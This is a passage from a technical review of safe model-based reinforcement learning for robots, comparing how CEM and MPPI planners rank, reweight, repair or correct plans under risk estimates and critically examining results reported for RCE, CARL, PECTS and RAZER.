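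Refitting the model to different parts of the data may not reveal this optimism either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the estimated model is accurate on average and changes little when refitted, but still overstates how much a new decision rule would improve results. Splitting or resampling the data reproduces the same optimism, so a plan can be overoptimistic even when models trained on resamples agree closely.

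Trials in the real environment avoid model error, and the bounds of Vincent and colleagues also apply to them. Showing that a fixed controller has a violation probability of at most 2% would take 149 real trials without a violation. The controller of a robot that is still learning keeps changing, so 149 episodes without a violation would not justify the same bound for the next episode.

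## How the planner uses the risk estimate to choose actions

A planner can use the risk estimate in several ways, so two planners with the same models, rollouts and risk measure can choose different actions. A planner can subtract the risk from the reward, rank every safe plan above every unsafe one, or give unsafe plans less weight in an average. It can also discard or repair unsafe plans during the search. Some controllers instead plan to maximize reward, then correct the chosen action just before the robot executes it. The choice of method matters most when few plans are safe, which tends to happen near a hazard.

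### Penalties and feasible-first ranking

As in the comparison of plans A and B, a planner with a penalty gives plan $i$ the score

$$J_i = R_i - \lambda \hat C_i,$$

where $R_i$ is the predicted reward and $\hat C_i$ the estimated risk. The $k$ plans with the highest scores form CEM's elite set. A feasible-first planner never adds reward and risk together. It uses the risk only to decide which plans are feasible, meaning within the permitted limit $d$, and compares rewards among those.

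*Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wen and Topcu, 2018) adapts CEM to put feasibility before reward. The method searches over policies instead of action plans, but the selection works the same way. If at least $k$ candidates are feasible, it keeps the $k$ feasible ones with the highest reward. Otherwise it keeps the $k$ candidates with the lowest cost, whatever their reward, so the search moves toward the feasible region first. Some earlier CEM motion planners discarded every trajectory that broke a constraint, which left nothing to guide the search when all of them did.

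Liu and colleagues use a stricter version in their robust cross-entropy method. If any plans are feasible, the planner refits its distribution to feasible plans only, even when there are fewer than $k$. If none is feasible, it ranks plans by cost instead.

That fallback ranking discounts later costs steeply. A violation at the first predicted step counts as 1, at the second as 0.4 and at the third as 0.16, so an immediate violation outweighs violations at all later steps combined. The planner therefore ranks plans that postpone a violation higher, even if the robot would then stay in the hazard longer. This is reasonable for a robot that replans at every step and may find a way to avoid the violation in the meantime. Less sensibly, the published algorithm returns the elite plan with the highest reward, which need not be the one with the lowest cost when no plan is feasible.

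A robot may also have several constraints that it cannot satisfy at the same time. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) ranks them by importance, for example avoiding people first, hazard zones second and delays third. The search finds the first constraint in this ranking that no candidate can satisfy along with all the more important ones. Among the candidates that satisfy the more important ones, it favours those that come closest to satisfying this constraint.

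### When the two rules keep different plans

Suppose the limit is zero, so a feasible plan has an estimated risk of 0. Let $c_{\min}$ be the lowest risk of any unsafe plan and $\Delta R$ the largest difference in reward between two plans. A feasible plan then beats an unsafe one by at least $\lambda c_{\min} - \Delta R$, so every feasible plan ranks above every unsafe plan if

$$\lambda > \frac{\Delta R}{c_{\min}}.$$

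If at least $k$ plans are feasible, a penalty this large selects the same elites as a feasible-first rule, so CEM refits to the same distribution.

The penalty weight $\lambda$ needed to rule out predicted violations depends on the risk measure. With 20 rollouts and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, the lowest positive mean cost is 1/20, while the lowest positive worst-case cost is 1. If rewards differ by at most 1, $\lambda$ must exceed 20 with the mean but only 1 with the worst case. At $\lambda = 5$, a planner using the worst case therefore avoids all predicted violations when it can, while one using the mean may accept some for a higher reward, so a researcher who compares the measures at this setting is not comparing equally strict planners.

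The equivalence also fails if the limit is above zero. With a limit of 0.25, a plan with a reward of 1.0 and a risk of 0.25 is feasible, and a feasible-first planner chooses it over a plan with a reward of 0.8 and no risk. With a penalty of $\lambda = 10$, the plans score −1.5 and 0.8, so the planner selects the safer one, although the limit doesn't require it. The designer can avoid this by penalising only the risk above the limit.

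The rules also part when fewer than $k$ plans are feasible. To see how, reduce each plan to one steering number and let $k = 12$. Four safe plans steer left, at −1, and the remaining plans steer into the hazard, at +1. Even an enormous penalty leaves eight places in the elite set that only unsafe plans can fill, and the new mean is

$$\frac{4 \times (-1) + 8 \times 1}{12} \approx +0.33.$$

Liu and colleagues' rule keeps only the four safe plans, so its mean is −1. Wen and Topcu's rule adds eight unsafe plans to fill the elite set, which gives a mean of +0.33 if all the unsafe plans have the same cost. Their method also weights elites by reward, so the mean rises to +0.6 if the unsafe plans earn twice as much as the safe ones. A cost that measures how badly each plan fails would help, because the method could then fill the set with plans that fail only slightly. If those eight plans were at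 +0.1 instead of +1, the mean before weighting would be −0.27.

Liu and colleagues give essentially this explanation for why their planner caused fewer violations than a CEM planner with a penalty and the same learned models. Unsafe elites pull the mean towards the hazard, so the next round produces more unsafe plans. But the effect may be short-lived. They sample 500 plans per round, so the rules differ only when fewer than 12 (2.4%) are feasible. In the example, the penalty planner's new distribution has a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.94. If every steering number below 0 is safe, about 36% of the next 500 plans will be safe, and from then on both rules keep the same elites. In practice, the shortage of safe plans could last longer, because a plan with 16 numbers may need several of them to be right at once to be safe.

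If only one of the 500 plans is feasible and the planner refits to it alone, the variance becomes zero and the search ends with that plan, however low its reward. Keeping some unsafe plans preserves variety, which matters when the best safe route lies on the far side of an unsafe region. *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses stochastic ranking for this reason. When at least one of two candidates is infeasible, the method usually favours the one with fewer violations, but with a set probability it compares them on reward instead.

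### Penalties that are too small

If the penalty weight $\lambda$ is small, the planner may choose unsafe plans even when many safe ones are available. An unsafe plan scores higher than a safe one whenever its extra reward exceeds $\lambda$ times its extra risk. In the Safety Gym tasks that Liu and colleagues used, reaching the goal earns a bonus of 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a plan that spends all eight predicted steps in a hazard loses only 0.8. If it reaches the goal and the safe plans do not, it can outscore them even when every model predicts every violation. The elite set then fills with such plans, and each round of the search moves closer to the hazard.

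CEM uses only the ranking of the scores, so raising $\lambda$ beyond the threshold changes nothing while enough plans are feasible. MPPI also uses the size of the differences between scores. With a temperature of 1 and a penalty of 1,000, an unsafe plan has practically no weight if a safe plan exists. If all plans are unsafe, a risk difference of 0.01 between two plans changes their penalties by 10, which gives the less risky plan about 22,000 times the weight of the other at equal reward. The weighted average then depends on very few plans.

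### Reweighting plans by their chance of being safe

Ezeji, Ziegltrum and colleagues (2025), in *BC-MPPI*, avoid choosing a penalty by multiplying each plan's MPPI weight by its estimated probability of satisfying all the constraints. For constraint $j$, a neural network predicts a value with mean $m_{ij}$ and standard deviation $s_{ij}$, where a negative value means that plan $i$ satisfies the constraint. The new weight is

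$$w_i \propto e^{J_i/\tau}\prod_j p_{ij}, \qquad p_{ij} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m_{ij}}{s_{ij}}\right),$$

where $J_i$ is here the score without a safety penalty, $\tau$ the temperature and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The product treats the constraints as independent.

Multiplying a plan's weight by a probability $p$ has the same effect as subtracting $-\tau \log p$ from its score, so this is still a penalty, but a logarithmic one. A 50% chance of being safe lowers a plan's score by $0.69\tau$, and a 1% chance lowers it by $4.6\tau$. A high enough reward can therefore still outweigh the risk. A plan that has only a 1% chance of being safe but scores $5\tau$ higher gets about 1.5 times the weight of a plan that is certainly safe. If every plan has the same low chance of being safe, the factor cancels out.

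Ezeji and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, among 3 to 15 obstacles. They report fewer collisions than with classic MPPI in the most complex scenarios, but give no numbers for the difference. Another baseline, MPPI with a penalty of 1,000 for violations, never reached the target, even in the simplest scenario. They conclude that penalties are not enough for safety, but the failure is at least as much evidence that the baseline was badly designed, since other MPPI controllers that use penalties, such as the racing controller of Yin and colleagues, do reach their goals.

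The network is also weak evidence for the method. Ezeji and colleagues trained it beforehand on 1,000 simulated rollouts, and it explained only about 8% of the variation in constraint violations on held-out data. Its inputs were 13 numbers describing the drone's state and 100 planned control values, apparently without the obstacles' positions. From these inputs, it could hardly predict which plans would hit a moving obstacle, so it is unclear why collisions fell.

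### Why an average of safe plans can be unsafe

Even if every plan that receives weight is safe, MPPI's average of them may hit an obstacle. Suppose an obstacle covers positions from −0.5 to 0.5, half the plans pass it on the left at −1 and half on the right at +1. If the left-hand plans have a total weight of $w$, the average is at $1 - 2w$, so it clears the obstacle only if one side has more than 75% of the weight. This requires a difference in score of at least

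$$\tau \ln 3 \approx 1.1\,\tau.$$

A lower temperature makes such collisions less likely, but the result then depends on fewer plans.

CEM has the same problem if the planner executes the mean of its final distribution. In this example, the refitted distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 38% of the next plans hit the obstacle. Later rounds usually settle on one side, but the search may run out of rounds first. Liu and colleagues avoid averaging by returning the best single plan. Alternatively, the planner can simulate the averaged plan too and reject it if it is unsafe.

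*DualGuard MPPI* (2025) shows that averaging can produce an unsafe action even when the controller makes every sampled trajectory safe. In a simulated navigation task, the safe trajectories split around an obstacle, so their average could drive the vehicle into it. The controller therefore also checks the averaged action before executing it.

### Repairing unsafe plans during the search

Kaypak and colleagues handle the shortage of safe plans by repairing unsafe ones. Their controller, PECTS, relies on a control barrier function, a function $h$ that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. They train a neural network to approximate $h$ from the safe and unsafe states that the robot's sensor labels. At every step of a rollout, the planner requires

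$$\mathbb{E}[h(s_{t+1})] \ge \kappa\, h(s_t),$$

with $\kappa = 0.95$. The safety margin $h$ may therefore shrink by at most 5% per step on average. If it is 0.40 now, its expected value at the next step must be at least 0.38. A robot can move towards an obstacle, but must slow its approach as it gets closer. An ordinary penalty on unsafe states has no effect until a predicted state is already unsafe.

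At each time step, the search works as follows:

1. The planner samples plans and simulates them all one step at a time with the ensemble, checking the barrier condition at every step.
2. If a plan fails the check at step $t$, the planner replaces its actions up to that step with those of another plan that is still safe. It updates the simulated states and the accumulated reward to match.
3. The repaired plan keeps its own later actions, so the plans remain varied. The planner continues to check it and repairs it again if necessary.
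4. If every plan has failed at the same step, the planner resets its starting plan to zero and begins again.
5. After five failed attempts, it switches to a recovery mode, which ignores the reward and the hard constraint and tries to increase the safety margin.

The recovery mode maximises a weighted sum over the predicted steps. The term for each step is

$$h(\bar s_{t+1}) - \kappa h(s_t) - L\sqrt{v_{t+1}},$$

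where $\bar s_{t+1}$ is the predicted mean of the next state, $v_{t+1}$ is its total predicted variance and $L$ limits how steeply $h$ can change. If this quantity is positive or zero, the barrier condition holds even after allowing for the predicted noise. The first step has a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the tenth 1/10, so the robot concentrates on the immediate danger.

When safe plans are scarce, repairing plans can still fill the elite set without including unsafe ones, which neither a penalty nor Liu and colleagues' rule can do. But if only four of 500 plans have a safe beginning, all 500 soon share those four beginnings. Since the robot executes only the first action of a plan, it may have far fewer choices than plans.

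#### Results for PECTS

Kaypak and colleagues tested PECTS with three simulated robots: a unicycle model, a car and a point mass that the controller accelerates in two dimensions. Each robot had to follow a circle between two walls and, in a separate task, reach a goal among obstacles. The closest baseline, PETS+SC, combines the PETS planner with a learned safety classifier and a penalty of 1,000 for unsafe states. The average reward on the circle was about 1 per step, so this penalty was very large. For each method and task, they trained five policies and tested each on the same 200 episodes:

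| Task | PECTS | Safe episodes | PETS+SC | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, circle | reward 1,195 | 100% | reward 1,275 | 100% |
| Car, circle | reward 1,154 | 100% | reward 1,239 | 89.5% |
| Point mass, circle | reward 1,107 | 100% | reward 1,149 | 100% |
| Unicycle, goal | 99.9% success | 100% | 90.8% success | 100% |
| Car, goal | 98.0% success | 100% | 77.4% success | 100% |
| Point mass, goal | 100% success | 100% | 99.5% success | 100% |

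The large penalty achieved perfect safety in five of the six tasks and earned 4% to 7% more reward than PECTS on the circle tasks. PECTS was better at reaching goals, especially with the car. The three model-free baselines were less safe overall, with as few as 76.6% of episodes safe in one task, even though they trained for 5,000 episodes instead of 500.

The comparison doesn't show which part of PECTS made the difference. PECTS uses a barrier function where PETS+SC uses a classifier, applies a condition before the robot reaches an unsafe state, repairs plans and has a recovery mode. Kaypak and colleagues report no ablations, which would remove these parts one at a time. Comparing PECTS with a version that has the same barrier condition but uses a penalty instead of repairs would test the effect of the search.

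They also measured safety only after training. Early in training, the planner often found no feasible plan and used its recovery mode. This became rarer later and did not happen in the final evaluation. The published results do not count violations in the early episodes, when they are most likely.

The barrier condition comes with a theoretical bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within $K$ steps. In one episode with the car, an earlier version of the bound stayed close to 1, which is too high to be useful. The new version was close to 0 for 25 steps, but for 40 and 50 steps it rose when the car was near a wall. The planner looks 40 steps ahead with the car, so the bound gives less assurance near walls, where it is most needed. The bound weakens over longer horizons partly because the condition guarantees only a fraction $\kappa^K$ of the current margin, which is 28% after 25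 steps and 13% after 40. The calculation also used the true distribution of the noise, which a learning robot would not have.

### Correcting the chosen action afterwards

Instead of making the search safe, a controller can let it pursue reward and then adjust the result. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, use MPPI to propose an action $u_{\text{ref}}$ and then solve

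$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{ref}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t) + S,$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is the state that the learned model predicts after action $u$. The robot executes the permitted action closest to the proposal. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the margin $h$ may shrink by up to 70% in one step, apart from the allowance $S$ for errors in the model.

The controller sets the allowance $S$ by adaptive conformal prediction. It records the errors in its earlier predictions of the barrier condition and chooses $S$ to cover about 98% of them. It increases $S$ after a new error exceeds it and gradually decreases $S$ while errors stay within it.

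Their learned model is control-affine, so for a given state the predicted next state changes linearly with the action. This makes the correction fast to compute. It took about 0.4 milliseconds in their tests, roughly a seventh of the time needed with a model that lacks this structure. MPPI plans with a randomly drawn version of the model to encourage exploration, while the correction uses the best estimate.

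Zhou and colleagues repeated the whole training process 100 times for a cart balancing a pole and for a quadrotor. They counted a run as safe only if $h$ stayed positive in every training episode, so unlike Kaypak and colleagues they measured safety during learning:

| Controller | Cart: safe runs | Cart: average lowest $h$ | Quadrotor: safe runs | Quadrotor: average lowest $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
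| No correction | 0% | −1.69 | 0% | −0.26 |
| Correction without $S$ | 19% | −0.013 | 0% | −0.029 |
| Correction with $S$ | 100% | 0.042 | 98% | 0.010 |

Even without the allowance for error, the correction reduced the depth of the worst violation by about 99% on the cart and 89% on the quadrotor. Adding the allowance greatly increased the share of safe runs, mainly by preventing the small violations that remained. If a slight overshoot does little harm, most of the benefit came from the correction itself. The controller in the first row also used a different learned model, so only the comparison between the other two rows isolates a single change.

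Zhou and colleagues gave these robots the exact safe set and an approximate model, in which the cart weighed 1.5 units and the quadrotor 0.8, when both actually weighed 1.0. The robots had to learn the remaining error in their dynamics but did not have to discover any hazards. The 98% target applies to individual predictions, not to whole runs, so the results were much better than this target alone would imply.

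*Model Predictive Path Integral Methods with Reach-Avoid Tasks and Control Barrier Functions* (2024) found a similar benefit in one five-second simulation. MPPI with 20,000 samples hit an obstacle, while the same planner with a barrier-based correction avoided every obstacle and reached the goal. But the planner used a model without noise, so the correction may have made up for the lack of a risk estimate.

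A correction that the planner does not simulate can leave the robot stuck. If the planner keeps proposing a straight path through a hazard, the correction can stop the robot at the edge at every step, even though a short detour exists. *Guaranteed-Safe MPPI Through Composite Control Barrier Functions for Efficient Sampling* (2024) therefore corrects the actions inside each rollout before simulating them. The predicted rewards then account for the corrections, and every sampled trajectory is safe, so the planner wastes no computation on unsafe plans. The method requires known obstacles.

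With several obstacles, such a controller must also combine several barrier functions into one. A common way is to replace their minimum with a smooth approximation,

$$h_\rho = -\frac{1}{\rho}\log\sum_j e^{-\rho h_j},$$

which is never higher than the true minimum. *Exact-Safe MPPI* (2026) points out that a smooth approximation can make the controller reject safe plans, especially when two barriers have nearly equal values. For example, if a robot drives through the middle of a gap with $h = 0.1$ on both sides, the formula with $\rho = 5$ gives about −0.04 and marks the position as unsafe. Using the exact minimum keeps the gap open.

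## Violations during learning: experiments that vary the treatment of risk

Many of the experiments described so far gave the planner a model of the robot in advance or measured safety only after training. In 2020 and 2021, three research groups compared planners that handled risk differently and counted violations during learning. Each group found fewer violations with its own method, often by a large margin. But most of these comparisons changed more than one part of the planner, so the risk measure may explain less of the improvement than it appears to.

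### The robust cross-entropy method (2020)

Liu and colleagues call their planner the robust cross-entropy method (RCE). It predicts the reward and cost of a plan $X$ as

$$R(X) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} r(s^b_{t+1}), \qquad C(X) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \beta^t \max_b c(s^b_{t+1}),$$

where $B$ is the number of models and $s^b_{t+1}$ is the state that model $b$ predicts. The discounts are $\gamma = 0.98$ for reward and $\beta = 0.4$ for cost. The planner averages the reward over the models, but counts a step as unsafe if even one model predicts a violation there.

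Each network predicts the next state deterministically, so every plan gets one rollout per network. All rollouts use the same classifier for unsafe states, so the maximum accounts for disagreement about where the robot will be but not about which states are unsafe.

RCE takes the maximum at each step and then adds up the steps, which is more cautious than adding first. The steep discount keeps the difference small. If five models each predict one violation, each at a different step from the first to the fifth, the total is about 1.65, compared with at most 1 for any single rollout.

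The experiments used the Point and Car robots on levels 1 and 2 of the Safety Gym Goal task, where entering a hazard or touching a vase has a cost of 1. Point had four models and Car had five. Liu and colleagues compared RCE with two planners that subtract a penalty for predicted violations from the reward. One used ordinary CEM. The other used random shooting, which draws 5,000 plans once and picks the best without refining them. All three planners looked eight steps ahead, and RCE and CEM both kept 12 elites from 500 plans per round. The average number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps was:

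| Task | RCE | CEM with penalty | Random shooting with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| PointGoal2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| CarGoal1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| CarGoal2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

RCE had between 69% and 93% fewer violations than CEM with a penalty. Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 violations per 1,000 steps for the original benchmark, which is equivalent to 250 in 10,000 steps. RCE stayed below 250 on all four tasks, and the planners with penalties did so on the two level 1 tasks.

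The individual numbers are imprecise because each is an average over only three training runs and violations tend to come in clusters. A script in the study's code repository, *Constrained Model-based RL with Robust Cross Entropy Method* (liuzuxin), averages the recorded costs across runs and then adds them up, which hides how much the runs differed. On PointGoal1, the three runs had 553 violations in total with penalised CEM and 48 with RCE. If episodes lasted 1,000 steps, as in the original benchmark, a robot stuck in a hazard for half of one episode could account for nearly all of that difference. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the results differ in the same direction in all four tasks.

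RCE also earned less reward than the other planners. Liu and colleagues call its reward "slightly lower" and show it only as curves. They attribute the gap to the fact that the quickest way to the goal is to ignore the hazards and drive straight. Their ranking puts safety first and compares reward only between methods with equal cost, so RCE would rank first however much less reward it earned.

The planners also learned much faster than model-free methods. On PointGoal1 they converged after about 10,000 steps, including 5,000 random ones, while TRPO-Lagrangian, a model-free method with an adjustable penalty, needed 4 million. Liu and colleagues describe this as a 40-fold improvement, but the reported step counts differ by a factor of 400. They also report that model-free methods had "several orders of magnitude" more violations. This comparison must include violations from the model-free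 methods' much longer training, since a robot can violate the constraint at most 10,000 times in 10,000 steps.

### What the comparison with penalised CEM isolates

According to Liu and colleagues, the planners with penalties use the same models and the same method of sampling trajectories as RCE, and differ only in "the optimization procedure". But their formulas and settings show three differences between RCE and penalised CEM:

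| Part of the planner | RCE | CEM with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cost across models | Maximum | Mean, according to the published formula |
| Discount on cost per step | 0.4 | 0.98 |
| How cost affects selection | Feasible plans first | Reward minus $\lambda$ times cost |

The penalised planners' published objective is the expected value of reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. Liu and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as large but do not give its value, and they do not state the limit below which RCE treats a plan as feasible. That limit is probably zero, because their problem definition requires zero cost at every step.

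If the cost limit for a feasible plan is zero, a planner that puts feasible plans first would accept the same plans with the mean over the models as with the maximum, and with a discount of 0.98 as with 0.4. Costs are never negative, so the maximum is zero exactly when the mean is zero, and the discounted sum is zero only if every term is zero. The maximum and the discount therefore only affect how the planner ranks plans when none is feasible.

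Ranking plans by their worst-case cost doesn't always favour the plan that looks safer. Suppose one of four models predicts that plan A will violate the constraint at the first step, while the other three predict no violation. All four predict that plan B will violate it at the second step. RCE gives plan A a cost of 1 and plan B a discounted cost of 0.4, so it selects plan B, even though every model predicts a violation. Averaging the models' costs with the same discount would give plan A 0.25 and plan B 0.4, reversing the ranking.

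With a limit above zero, the discount would matter much more. At a limit of 0.11, for example, a plan could enter a hazard at the fourth step and stay there until the eighth, because its total discounted cost would be 0.106.

The value of $\lambda$ is just as important for the penalised planners. With four models, the smallest penalty for a predicted violation occurs when one model predicts it at the last step. This penalty is

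$$\lambda \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times 0.98^7 \approx 0.22\,\lambda.$$

If the rewards of any two plans differ by at most 1, any $\lambda$ above about 4.6 ranks every plan without predicted violations above every plan with one. Penalised CEM would then select different elites than RCE would only when fewer than 12 plans were feasible. Liu and colleagues use this situation to explain their results, arguing that unsafe elites pull the search towards the hazard.

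The results for random shooting cast some doubt on this explanation. Random shooting has no elite set, so if unsafe elites were the main cause of CEM's violations, it should have had far fewer. It had 8% to 19% fewer than CEM in three tasks and 34% more in the fourth. RCE's advantage over both was much larger, which suggests that something the two penalised planners have in common matters more than unsafe elites.

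The penalty may have been too small. Liu and colleagues write that the penalised planners sacrificed safety to gain reward. With a large enough $\lambda$, a planner would not do this when it had found a plan without predicted violations. Alternatively, random shooting may have caused violations for a different reason than CEM, because it never refines its samples and so may have found fewer good plans. Running the penalised planners with several values of $\lambda$ would help to separate these explanations.

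Each planner also gathered its own data during training, so differences in early behaviour led to differences in the models. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a workshop version of the paper, adds a test on PointGoal1 that fixes the dynamics models, the classifier and the random seed, and changes only the planner. RCE again had the lowest cost throughout. At around 1,000 steps, the robot met a difficult layout. The cost jumped for both penalised planners, while RCE lost some reward but had no violations.

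This test shows that RCE's advantage does not come only from collecting better data. However, it uses a single seed on one task, and the planners still differ in all the ways listed above, so it does not show which difference matters.

### A later comparison of worst-case and expected cost

OmniSafe, a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, later provided a closer test of the risk measure. It includes RCE and a planner based on the constrained cross-entropy method (CCE) of Wen and Topcu, which also puts feasible plans first but uses expected cost. In OmniSafe's source code, the RCE planner extends the CCE planner and replaces the function that selects the elites, so the two share other parts of the search.

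OmniSafe's *Model-based Algorithms* reports their performance on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks after a million training steps, with a cost limit of 1. The benchmark script uses five random seeds. The other planners in the table are PETS, which ignores cost; CAP, which adjusts a safety penalty during training; and SafeLOOP, which combines planning with a learned policy:

| Planner | PointGoal1: reward | PointGoal1: cost | CarGoal1: reward | CarGoal1: cost |
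|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETS | 27.7 | 49.2 | 33.1 | 61.2 |
| CCE (expected cost) | 25.0 | 1.9 | 27.6 | 1.0 |
| RCE (worst-case cost) | 25.4 | 2.5 | 29.1 | 1.0 |
| CAP | 9.5 | 0.6 | 23.3 | 0.5 |
| SafeLOOP | 22.9 | 0.04 | 22.1 | 0.2 |

Using the worst case instead of the expected cost did not make the final controller safer. The costs were equal with the Car robot and slightly higher for RCE with the Point robot, though that difference is within the reported variation. Both planners had at least 95% lower cost than PETS and between 8% and 17% less reward. This comparison is the clearest numerical evidence of how much reward RCE loses, although PETS is not the penalised planner from the original study.

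These results suggest that putting feasible plans first matters more than taking the worst case, but they don't show whether this holds for violations during learning. After a million steps, the models have been trained on most situations many times, so their predictions probably agree, which makes the mean and the worst case the same. A worst-case planner would have its largest advantage early in training, when the predictions differ most, but OmniSafe's table does not count violations in that period.

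### CARL: low rewards or predicted catastrophes (2020)

Zhang and colleagues trained robots in sandbox environments, then had them adapt to a new environment where mistakes matter. They counted catastrophes only in the new environment, and each one ended the episode. They compared two versions of their planner, CARL, with a standard planner that had the same sandbox training and also kept learning, but maximised only the average predicted reward.

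The first version is pessimistic about reward. It ranks a plan $A$ by its worst half of predicted rewards,

$$R_{\text{tail}}(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,r_i \le \operatorname{median}(r)} r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $N$ is the number of rollouts. Apart from a constant factor, this is the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ of the lost reward. It requires no labels for unsafe states, but it can detect a danger only if the danger lowers the reward. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that puts its wheels on the curb to get around a corner quickly. Even the worst half of its rollouts could have high rewards.

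The second version uses labelled catastrophes from the practice environments. It subtracts a penalty from the average reward:

$$R(A) - \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\text{number of models with } c_t > q}{B}.$$

Here $c_t$ is a model's predicted probability of catastrophe at step $t$, and $q$ is a threshold that Zhang and colleagues set to 0.5. Suppose five models predict 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Two of the five exceed the threshold, so the step adds 0.4 to the sum, whereas the mean prediction is 0.48. The step would add 1 at a threshold of 0.25 and nothing at 0.75.

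The penalty weight $\lambda$ was 10,000 times the number of models, so each model that predicts a catastrophe at one step lowers a plan's score by 10,000. The best reward on the half-cheetah task was only about 1,400 for a whole episode. The planner in effect chooses the plan with the fewest such predictions and uses reward mainly to break ties. This makes it very cautious, even though the penalty is an average over models.

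#### Results on four tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions with ten random seeds. In the first three tasks, the robots had 10 episodes to adapt. In the fourth, a robotic hand had to rotate two balls in its palm, and adaptation took 15 rounds of 35 attempts. That task used a different planner because PETS could not learn it. The target environments generally lay outside the range of the practice environments:

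| Task and change | Worst half of rewards | Penalty on predicted catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Cart balancing a pole: much longer pole | Best reward above 70 with the longest pole, but a catastrophe in nearly every episode | The same |
| Half-cheetah, a running robot: front foot disabled | Reward about 750, compared with nearly 1,200 for the standard planner | Reward about 1,400 and the fewest catastrophes |
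| Car turning a corner: wider car | Collisions in nearly every episode with the widest car | Far fewer collisions, and the only method to complete the turn with the widest car |
| Hand rotating balls: different ball sizes | More drops than the standard planner at every size | Fewer drops at every size and higher reward at five of six |

The penalty on catastrophes worked better than the other version in three tasks. On the pole task with the longest pole, both versions did better than the standard planner by delaying the catastrophe, though they rarely prevented it. In familiar conditions, the penalty slightly reduced the reward on the pole and driving tasks, so it helped mainly when the new environment differed from the practice ones.

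Pessimism about reward even made the planner worse on the half-cheetah and hand tasks. In the half-cheetah task, a catastrophe occurs when the robot's head touches the floor. This did not end an episode during practice, so a plan could still earn reward afterwards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pessimism about reward was not enough to prevent such falls.

This explanation works less well for the hand, because dropping a ball has a large negative reward. A possible reason is that this task uses only three models, which predict without random noise. If each plan gets one rollout per model, the worst half consists of one or two rollouts, too few to estimate the risk well.

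The two versions differ in both signal and risk measure. The first averages the tail of the reward distribution, while the second averages over all the models but adds information about catastrophes. Zhang and colleagues did not test a planner that used the tail of the predicted catastrophes, so their results show that a separate safety signal helped, but not whether expected cost is better or worse than CVaR. Comparing the standard planner with the first version is a more direct test of CVaR, since both use only reward. That comparison shows no consistent benefit from CVaR.

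Their measures also have limits. The reported reward is the highest in any episode so far, so a robot that fails nine times and succeeds once gets full credit for its success. Each episode can contain at most one catastrophe, so on the pole task an immediate fall and a late one are counted almost identically.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the second version with standard planning, using the same model weights and starting from the same moment. With the penalty, the car drove more slowly and took a wider turn, while with standard planning it clipped the corner. Also with the penalty, the cart kept the pole more upright but used more of its rail, which increased the risk of running off the end. These are single recordings, but they show that the penalty itself changed the behaviour, independently of any effect on the data the robot collected.

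#### Why more caution did not always help

Zhang and colleagues' simplest test varied only the threshold $q$, which they set to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on all four tasks. A lower threshold makes the planner count weaker predictions of catastrophe.

The most cautious setting did not always lead to the fewest catastrophes. On the driving task, the most cautious threshold, 0.25, performed much worse than the other two. The car often refused to turn because nearly every way around the corner seemed to risk touching the road boundary. It then sometimes hit other parts of the boundary that it had not encountered in practice. The least cautious threshold, 0.75, caused the most collisions with unusually wide cars.

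On the half-cheetah task, all three settings led to similar numbers of head collisions. A threshold of 0.25 delayed the collisions in the first episodes, which gave the robot a higher reward at the start, but the other two settings performed better by the end. The threshold made little overall difference on the pole and hand tasks. In familiar conditions, a threshold of 0.75 worked best for both the pole and the car.

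The failure to turn shows a limit of any planner that only compares predicted risks. Avoiding one danger takes the robot somewhere else, which the planner may have learned less about. If the classifier has not learned that the other boundary is dangerous, avoiding the first boundary more strongly makes the robot more likely to reach the second.

### RAZER: a limit on the probability of violation (2021)

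Vlastelica and colleagues presented RAZER at the 2021 Conference on Robot Learning, under an earlier title. Its safety rule estimates the probability $p_t$ of a violation at each predicted step and adds a penalty whenever the estimate exceeds a threshold $\delta$:

$$\text{penalty} = w\sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}[p_t > \delta],$$

where $w$ is a large constant and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The estimate comes from the Gaussian that RAZER fits to the predicted states at each step. For a robot that has to keep its body below a height $h$, this gives

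$$p_t = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{h - m_t}{\sigma_t}\right),$$

where $m_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted height and $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function.

This estimate can detect a risk even if no rollout enters the forbidden region. Suppose the limit is 0.30 and the predicted height has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The probability of exceeding the limit is then about 5%. There is a 38% chance that 20 independent rollouts all stay below the limit, in which case a planner that averages their costs estimates zero risk. The Gaussian estimate would usually still be close to 5%, so RAZER would penalise the plan with $\delta$ = 1%.

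The penalty depends only on whether $p_t$ exceeds the threshold. With $\delta$ = 5%, probabilities of 6% and 100% lead to the same penalty, and a probability of 4.9% leads to none. The threshold also applies to each step separately. A plan with a violation probability just below 5% at each of 30 steps gets no penalty, yet the probability of at least one violation would be about 78% if the steps were independent.

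#### The half-cheetah under a low ceiling

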